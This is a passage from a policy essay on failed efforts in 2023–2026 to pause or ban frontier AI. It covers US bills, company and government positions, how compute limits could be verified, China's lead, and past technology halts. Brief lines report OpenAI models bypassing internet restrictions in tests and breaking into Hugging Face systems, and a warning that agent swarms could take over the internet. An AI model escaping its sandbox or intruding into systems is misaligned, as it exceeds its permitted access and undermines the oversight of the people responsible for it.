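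The moratorium would have lasted until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition was federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure they did not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The others concerned job losses, sharing the companies' wealth, electricity bills, climate change, local consent, subsidies and union labour. The draft also banned exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

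These conditions covered most of Americans' complaints about AI, but made it harder to win votes outside the left. A Republican who feared losing control of AI would also have had to support union labour standards. In *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, Leicht foresaw that the people most worried about catastrophe would probably lose any negotiation over the details, because they were weaker than the groups concerned with jobs or the environment.

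Leicht also doubted that an alliance of the populist left and right could pass anything. Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, but two moderate Democrats, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". A similar alliance had helped to defeat the moratorium on state laws. Leicht reasoned that people with different grievances can easily agree to block a measure, but to pass a halt they would have to agree on its terms. He opposes a pause, but what happened to the bill supports his argument.

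Sanders's bill had no Senate cosponsors, according to Legisletter. LegiScan (2026), which tracks legislation, recorded no action by the end of August beyond the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, the same committee that held the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, giving it ten supporters in a chamber of 435 (Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)).

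The industry's lobbyists had objected even before the announcement. A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and drain billions in local tax revenue. This lobbying probably did not decide the matter, however. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill on the first day as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Warner and Fetterman had rejected it almost as quickly.

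### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders came much closer to the pause campaign's demands on September 3, when he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill combined two demands that campaigners had made separately, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. The pause would have lasted until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have had to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before deploying it. Individuals who broke the rules would have faced up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty",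 according to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The bill from Casar and Sanders defined superintelligence more broadly than usual. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the sponsors wanted to ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design biological weapons. Depending on how a regulator read these terms, the permanent ban might have applied to some models already in use. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

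Senator Bernie Sanders's office also quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as each promising to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and said the bill would hold them to those promises. Some employees of the leading companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

Even so, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wanted a deal with China to end the AI race, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and there is no record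 of a committee voting on it.

A halt now had a champion in office, the well-known senator who sponsored both bills, and polls found majority support for the second. But it had no champion with influence over the people who schedule votes. Newsom and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, were both potential presidential candidates and could see that voters cared about AI, but they chose regulation over a halt. That month, Newsom sped up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Moore published a plan for regulation.

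### When the companies asked to slow down

A pause may have failed because the companies, which had money, expertise and access to officials, didn't want one. Several of them changed their minds in 2026, which should have made a halt much easier to obtain if their opposition was the decisive obstacle.

The change was quick. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) dismissed stopping or substantially slowing AI as untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on. By June, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was saying that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or briefly pause development. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories asked the American government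 to build the means to control the pace of development.

OpenAI's models had bypassed internet restrictions during tests and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He thought that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet.

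Altman and Musk agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, and Garekar reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft did too. Altman said he would delay selling shares in OpenAI to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

Amodei asked for a slowdown, with conditions. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. He also wanted common standards among companies in democratic countries, verifiable agreements with China, and tighter controls on chip exports so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). Finally, he asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which can punish competitors for agreeing to limit what they produce (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

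Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland, "We're leading China in AI," and said he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He said guardrails were possible, but "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen (MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He later called the warnings a hoax. At the United Nations the following week, he again opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

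Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium for the same reason as Trump. He preferred to let the companies take the lead in making AI safer, and feared that the United States would lose the race to China if it passed emergency legislation. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who advised Trump on AI, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that they needed permission. That was a fair challenge to any company able to delay its own models, but Sacks did not answer Amodei's argument that one company acting alone would not be enough.

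Democrats were more receptive, though their leaders did not ask for a halt either. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, urged immediate action. Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, now wanted a full pause on AI that improves itself. Few politicians changed their position so much, but he was also in the minority party.

On 29 September technology executives had lunch with Trump and Johnson at the White House. By then OpenAI had postponed a new model over safety concerns (The News International, *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify*, 2026). No government halt followed. Amodei tried again in November with principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

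### Was company opposition the decisive obstacle?

In September 2026, the heads of the companies that would have had to slow down told the president that they wanted to, and he still said no. This is strong evidence that the companies' opposition was not the only obstacle, since he could not have been protecting them from a slowdown they didn't want.

But business as a whole had not changed sides, and a politician who backed Amodei would still have made powerful enemies. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, considered the risks overblown, and Trump called the risks a hoax in a live phone call with him on 14 September. Investors had put enormous sums into data centres, and super PACs funded by people in the AI industry were spending heavily on that autumn's elections.

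It is also uncertain how much the executives were willing to give up. Sacks suspected them of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but did not think that the industry should police itself. It is easier to support a coordinated slowdown with several conditions than a law that stops a company's next training run, and the executives had not endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

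The companies had also helped create the argument that Trump used against them. At the May 2025 hearing, Altman called America's lead in AI critical, and the other executives warned that the country could fall behind China. By September 2026 Trump had built his policy on that idea, and a few statements from the same industry did not change his mind. The industry's earlier lobbying may therefore have mattered a good deal, even though its partial reversal came too late to help.

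Trump was prepared to block a model over a specific threat to national security, but he refused when executives asked him to slow the whole field, in which he believed America was winning. In June 2026 his administration used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Like the Italian order against ChatGPT in 2023, the ban restricted finished products and did not prevent anyone from training new ones.

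### British ministers gave the same answer

Liz Kendall, Labour's technology secretary, also rejected a pause in 2026, saying it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations" at Britain's expense. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* replied that nobody serious was asking Britain to stop alone. The group wanted an international agreement to pause frontier systems, and thought Britain should lead it as host of the 2023 summit. Kendall's objection was a good one against a pause by Britain alone, but it did not address the agreement PauseAI proposed.

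In September the UK government, by then under Andy Burnham, rejected a proposed "last-resort power" to shut down AI during an attack. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The power was meant for use after something had gone wrong, so it was a much smaller request than a halt. The next month the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026)).

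Jonathan Reynolds, the Labour business secretary, gave the fullest reason in December, when he said that Britain could not put the brakes on the most advanced AI with domestic legislation and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Three years earlier, in 2023, Rishi Sunak had instead argued that it was too early to regulate something that nobody fully understood. Most of the leading developers are American, which supports Reynolds's argument that Britain could not do it alone, but is also a reason to seek an agreement with other countries.

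### What 2026 can show about earlier years

The events of 2026 are an imperfect guide to what was possible between 2023 and 2025, because the people in charge had changed. Biden, who was president when the letter appeared, supported testing and reporting requirements and had spoken publicly about AI's dangers. Trump repealed those requirements. Trump's refusal therefore does not prove that Biden would have refused a joint request from Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis in 2023. They never made one, so nobody can know how Biden would have responded. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman argued against a fixed pause.

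In 2023 the case for a halt relied mainly on predictions. By 2026 its supporters could point to AI models that had broken into other companies' computers, and far more voters had noticed the issue. These changes should have made a halt easier to pass, but Congress still did not come near passing one. However, much more money also depended on continued development by then, and the rivalry with China had become central to American policy. A six-month pause in 2023 would have interrupted a smaller industry, at a time when Stuart Russell could tell senators that China's models were mostly inferior copies.

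The most useful evidence from 2026 is therefore that politicians still objected that other countries would carry on. Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted strict regulation, told the Senate in 2023 that the world would not wait. Trump, Johnson and Kendall gave versions of the same answer in 2026, under different governments, with more capable AI and with several of the companies now asking to slow down. Replacing the president or winning over the executives would probably not have been enough to secure a pause without a convincing reply to that objection.

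## Could a government have enforced a pause, and would rival states have kept to it?

Officials who rejected a pause in 2023 mostly argued that nobody could enforce it or that China would not stop. The strength of both objections depends on whether the pause would have been an agreement among the leading companies, one government's order to its own companies, or an agreement among several governments.

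| Question | Agreement among companies | Moratorium in one country | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Heads of the leading companies | The legislature | Governments, above all those of the United States and China |
| Under what authority? | Each company's control of its own work, within antitrust law | A new law | A treaty, plus a law in each country |
| How do breaches come to light? | Auditors, employees and rivals | Company declarations, chip records and whistleblowers | Inspectors, chip tracking, interviews and spies |
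| What ends it? | A set date, or one company leaving | Expiry, repeal or a court ruling | Agreed safety conditions, or a major power leaving |

### Who could have ordered a pause?

Any company could have delayed its own next model, but a joint promise to do so was legally riskier because of antitrust law. The American government might have been able to reduce that risk. The Defense Production Act lets a president sponsor agreements among competitors that serve national defence, and it gives companies that join some protection from antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether this power would cover a promise not to build something.

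*Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" that the leading company could carry out alone. The company would keep working until its models were nearly dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than its closest rival needed to catch up. With a two-year lead, it could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. But a company may not know how close its models are to being dangerous, or how far ahead it is.

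A moratorium in the United States would have covered most of the leading developers. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that no federal or state body had clear authority to impose one. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, is supposed to protect competition, but a moratorium would have made competitors stop and restart together. According to the commentary, there was also a good but untested argument that the First Amendment gives companies a right to train models on lawfully collected data. It predicted an immediate court challenge.

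These are strong reasons to doubt that a president or an agency could have acted alone. They apply less to Congress, which has broad power over interstate commerce and could have passed a law granting the missing authority. A judge might still have suspended that law while hearing a challenge to it, and a six-month moratorium could easily have expired before the courts ruled.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for an international halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that could admit other powerful states. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4, and monitor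 those above 10^22. They would also restrict research into better algorithms. If a state refused to comply, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt its AI projects.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which would be set by treaty, might last decades. One possible condition for lifting it is a years-long record of researchers solving the problem of making AI models reliably do what people intend. For the United States to join, two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to approve the treaty, more than the 60 votes that most bills need. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

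### How many chips does a forbidden training run need?

A government can enforce a limit on training compute by tracking chips, because a large run needs so many. The number needed is roughly the total operations in the run divided by the operations one chip can do in the time available.

A training run of 2×10^25 operations would need about 23,600 of Nvidia's A100s, a standard AI chip when OpenAI trained GPT-4, to finish in 90 days. An A100 can do 312×10^12 operations a second at its peak, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If developers get 35% of the peak speed, each chip completes about 8.5×10^20 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government, would need about 118,000 chips over the same period.

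These assumptions are close to outside estimates for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1×10^25 operations, although it labels the figure low-precision. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the length of the run at 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI also reports that developers typically get 30% to 50% of their chips' peak speed in large runs. Across that range, the example's 90-day run needs about 16,500 to 27,500 chips.

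A company trying to hide its work could use fewer chips for longer, since doubling the time halves the number needed, or it could buy faster chips. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, is about three times as fast, so around 7,400 would be enough. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, which puts the total at about $230 million. Few organisations could spend that much, and even fewer could do it without their suppliers noticing.

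### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Better algorithms can quickly weaken a fixed compute limit. If training a model of the same ability takes a third of the compute a year later, about 7,900 A100s can do what 23,600 did before.

Scher and colleagues take this threefold annual rate from earlier research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer, higher central estimate, that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The study combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then compared ability with training compute and release date. The range is wide largely because only three families of models had enough data to measure how much extra compute improves ability.

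The table applies both rates to the worked example.

| Time since the limit was set | A100s needed if compute needs fall threefold a year | A100s needed if they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 23,600 | 23,600 |
| 6 months | 13,600 | 9,600 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 2 years | 2,600 | 650 |
| 3 years | 870 | 110 |

The limit could therefore have stayed the same throughout a six-month pause, while a pause of several years would have required lowering it repeatedly. But steady rates are a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gains to two advances, chiefly the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also finds that efficiency improved far less for very small training runs than for large ones. A limit might therefore work better than the table suggests for some years, then fail suddenly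 after one discovery.

Measuring training compute also misses some kinds of progress. Developers can now improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. A company could do this throughout a training pause.

Meanwhile, the largest data centres have grown beyond what was needed to train GPT-4. Lee calculates that by December 2025 Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Counting the chips there would no longer have been enough to enforce the 2023 limit, so inspectors would have had to check what the chips were doing.

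### Could anyone have found a secret run?

Brookings claimed that breaches of a pause would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. It argued that AI needs only data and computing power, which are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials. It also said the government lacked the staff and technology to check compliance and would have to rely on companies to certify their own.

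PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues the opposite. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, only the Taiwanese company TSMC can manufacture those chips, and Nvidia designs the best ones for AI. PauseAI overstates Nvidia's position, since Google designs its own AI chips, but the supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

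Brookings was right that a pause would be hard to enforce on small models, which developers can train on rented or ordinary equipment. It was wrong to apply the same reasoning to models larger than GPT-4, because computing power on that scale was not readily accessible in 2023. It also understated the chance that whistleblowers would expose a violation, since hundreds of people work on a frontier model. A company that broke the rules to gain customers would also eventually have to show those customers the model.

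A government enforcing a moratorium in its own country may only need to know who owns the chips, since it can demand records from the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but has identified the sites of only about 15%. An international agreement would also require knowing where the chips are, because a government might be hiding them itself.

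Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, find that satellites reliably reveal data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is recognisable. A site a tenth as large has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. That sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better.

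A server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so the 23,600 chips in the worked example could need about 19 megawatts, well within what satellites can detect. A year later, the example's 7,900 chips would need about 6 megawatts. Developers can also split a run among several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and they therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. Five such sites would be enough for the 23,600-chip example. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

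Inspectors must find the chips and also establish what the chips are doing. The simplest method is to visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could begin such inspections immediately, but that most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion after interviews with 18 experts. It describes six largely separate ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage need little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that coached or threatened its employees. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A state could probably evade all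 three until engineers improve them substantially.

Most of this work came too late for the officials of spring 2023, but Yonadav Shavit published a detailed scheme for checking training runs by monitoring chips in March 2023, the month of the open letter. To enforce a six-month pause on a few American companies, a government could have combined sworn declarations, purchase records, site visits and protection for whistleblowers. Enforcement would have been imperfect, but companies would have found a large breach hard to hide. An agreement with China would have been much harder to enforce, since inspectors would have needed access to sites that both governments regard as sensitive.

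### Would China have continued?

The argument from China combines three claims: China would have kept developing frontier AI during a pause, it would have caught up, and its catching up would have been worse than the danger the pause avoided.

Chinese companies would very likely have kept training models. The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and no Chinese official offered to suspend training. Baker and colleagues note that Beijing retreated from stricter safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was "the greatest threat to security".

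But China could have carried on without breaking the pause that the letter proposed, because no known Chinese developer was close to building a system more powerful than GPT-4. The first Chinese model on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 operations is GLM-4, which the company Zhipu released in January 2024. Its training used roughly half as much compute as GPT-4's. China could have endorsed a six-month pause in March 2023 and given up almost nothing.

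A longer halt would have required much more of China, and there is little evidence of how its government would have responded. At Britain's 2023 AI summit, China signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These steps show that China would discuss the dangers and accept a narrow limit when the United States did the same. Neither step involved inspections or commercial sacrifice, so they are weak evidence that China would have accepted a pause.

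Baker and colleagues observe that American lawmakers and Chinese officials both backed away from ambitious rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Reliable inspections might have changed their decisions if both governments would have preferred mutual restraint but expected the other to cheat, though inspections would have made little difference if either simply wanted to win.

### Would China have caught up?

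Epoch AI finds that the most capable model in the world has been American since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in data through December 2025. A six-month pause would therefore have used up most of the average American lead.

The lead was probably larger than usual when the letter appeared, because GLM-4 came ten months after GPT-4 and used less compute. A pause from March to September 2023 would probably have ended before any Chinese developer caught up. By late 2025 there was less time for a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. PauseAI thinks a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough at first because other countries are "pretty far behind". That argument was reasonable for a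 short pause in 2023, but a seven-month lead is too small for an indefinite one.

The comparison also assumes that Chinese developers would have advanced at the same speed during an American pause. But some of their progress depended on American work, because they could learn from published research and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. A pause would have left them less new American work to copy, so catching up would have been easier than pulling ahead.

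Export controls would also have slowed China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it could have kept those rules during a pause. The controls had gaps, since Nvidia sold slightly weaker versions in China for another year and smugglers supplied other chips. They also encouraged China to make its own chips, and Huawei has since trained a model using more than 10^25 operations on processors it designed itself.

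The gap between Chinese and American models was still uncertain in 2026. In July, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap within "weeks". By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model took 93 days to match an earlier American one but still trailed the best by 11 or 12 points on a widely used index.

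Part of the disagreement over how far Chinese models lag comes from the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download with those that companies keep to themselves. The downloadable models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so public scores may make Chinese models look closer than they are.

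### Would that have been worse than the danger?

This judgement depends partly on values and heavily on how dangerous a person thinks advanced AI is. Brookings assumed AI would bring large benefits and manageable risks. On that view, a pause would have given up jobs, knowledge and influence for little in return. Scher and colleagues think AI could cause human extinction and consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable, so it matters much less to them which country builds it first.

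Someone who shares the fears behind a pause can still oppose an early one. If the United States will need its lead later, when models become truly dangerous, giving up six months of that lead to pause at a model like GPT-4 would be wasteful. *Pause For Thought* adds that the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced one would help their less careful rivals.

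Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. A national lead also does not guarantee caution. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and they may use the lead to release products faster unless something stops them.

The claim is weak for the six-month pause on either view. China would have gained some months to approach GPT-4's abilities, which were already on sale, and that would hardly have changed the balance of military power. The claim is stronger against an open-ended halt by one country, because rivals could eventually have built systems far more capable than that country's. The officials who warned about China rarely said which kind of pause they were arguing against.

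### Would a pause only have delayed a bigger jump?

Some researchers who worry about AI still oppose a pause, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and companies could use all the gains at once when the pause ended. *Pause For Thought* calls this "compute overhang". Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and correct faults in each model before building a slightly stronger one.

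The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in six months. Better algorithms add another 1.7-fold if they improve threefold a year. Together, these would let companies resume after a six-month pause with roughly four times as much effective computing power, or between five and six times as much if algorithms improve sixfold a year. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, so the jump after a six-month pause would have been small compared with one the industry had just made without a pause.

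The objection is much stronger against a long halt. Five years of growth at the same rates would multiply effective computing power by several hundred thousand. That is an upper limit, since companies forbidden to train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, and researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from. But even a small fraction of that growth would be a very large increase.

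Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps. They could also use the pause to set up a regulator to test each new generation of models, as the policy researcher David Manheim proposed in the debate that *Pause For Thought* describes. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, expected that political pressure would make it hard to end the pause gradually, particularly once other countries began to catch up.

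Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as training, so that fewer improvements accumulate during a halt. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Any measure that reduces the jump in capabilities after a halt also makes the halt more intrusive, and probably harder to pass.

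### What was impossible, and what did officials only believe was impossible?

Some forms of enforcement were technically impossible in 2023. No government could have verified remotely what another country's chips were computing, or ruled out every small hidden site. No fixed limit on computing operations could have contained AI's abilities for many years. These are serious objections to Yudkowsky's worldwide moratorium and to any long halt that depended on trust between the United States and China.

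Other obstacles, such as the lack of an enforcement body, were legal or institutional rather than technical. Congress could have removed them, but not quickly, which matters for a pause that was meant to start at once.

The United States could probably have stopped a few of its own companies from starting larger training runs for six months, at a tolerable risk, given the number of chips involved, the small group of owners and the distance to the nearest Chinese competitor. John Sherman of the Pentagon called a global halt virtually impossible, and he may well have been right about a complete and permanent one, but his reasoning does not rule out this shorter, domestic pause.

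It is still unknown whether China would have joined a longer pause. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and there is no record of either side proposing such a pause.

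## How have other technologies been halted, and how did the AI campaign compare?

Rival governments have suspended work on a dangerous technology before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no full-scale nuclear tests from November 1958 to August 1961, during the Cold War and without a treaty. Biologists, European governments and the American government have each halted other kinds of work since. These four halts differed widely in who wanted them and what they stopped, but in every case the people who made the decision already controlled the work. Almost nobody who called for a pause on AI in 2023 had that control over AI development.

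### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the course's instructor urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg suspended that line of work the following winter.

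Two years later other researchers copied frog genes in bacteria, using a method simple enough for many laboratories. Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

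Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but all of them observed it for the roughly seven months it lasted, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, with precautions ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for an international halt, cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research when they are unsure they can contain a new threat.

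The recombinant DNA moratorium is weaker evidence about companies, because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, after the halt had ended.

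Scientists followed the rules less strictly once there was money to be made. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene in early 1977, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results for weeks after they discovered the breach. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

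### Fallout and the nuclear test moratorium

The campaign against nuclear testing grew after an accident in 1954. An American test called Bravo, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how fear of fallout grew into a worldwide movement. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, strongly supported a test ban. President Dwight Eisenhower was interested too, and complained to advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that America needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and there was no progress toward a ban for four years.

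At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested them. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, and to renew the suspension annually if inspections worked and disarmament talks progressed (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower, 1958).

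All three governments hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union continued testing for a few days after talks opened. President Eisenhower protested in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) but kept to the American suspension. The suspension covered only test explosions, and both sides went on building bombs.

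The negotiators never agreed on inspections. The United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union usually offered three and suspected that inspectors would be spies. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

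Eisenhower's generals and weapons scientists opposed a halt to nuclear testing with the same argument American officials used against an AI pause in 2023, that the rival would cheat or pull ahead. Eisenhower halted testing anyway, so the argument is not always decisive. But he had advantages that nobody had with AI. The Soviet Union had publicly stopped first, the US government owned every bomb it would forgo testing, and distant instruments could detect most explosions.

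### Europe's unofficial stop on new modified crops

Companies needed approval to grow or sell a genetically modified (GM) crop in the European Union, so governments could halt new crops by not approving them. The EU cleared two modified carnations in October 1998 and then no other GM plant until 2004, according to a chronology on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops (*Commission approves Syngenta's maize*, 2004). By then it had authorised 18 modified organisms for commercial release.

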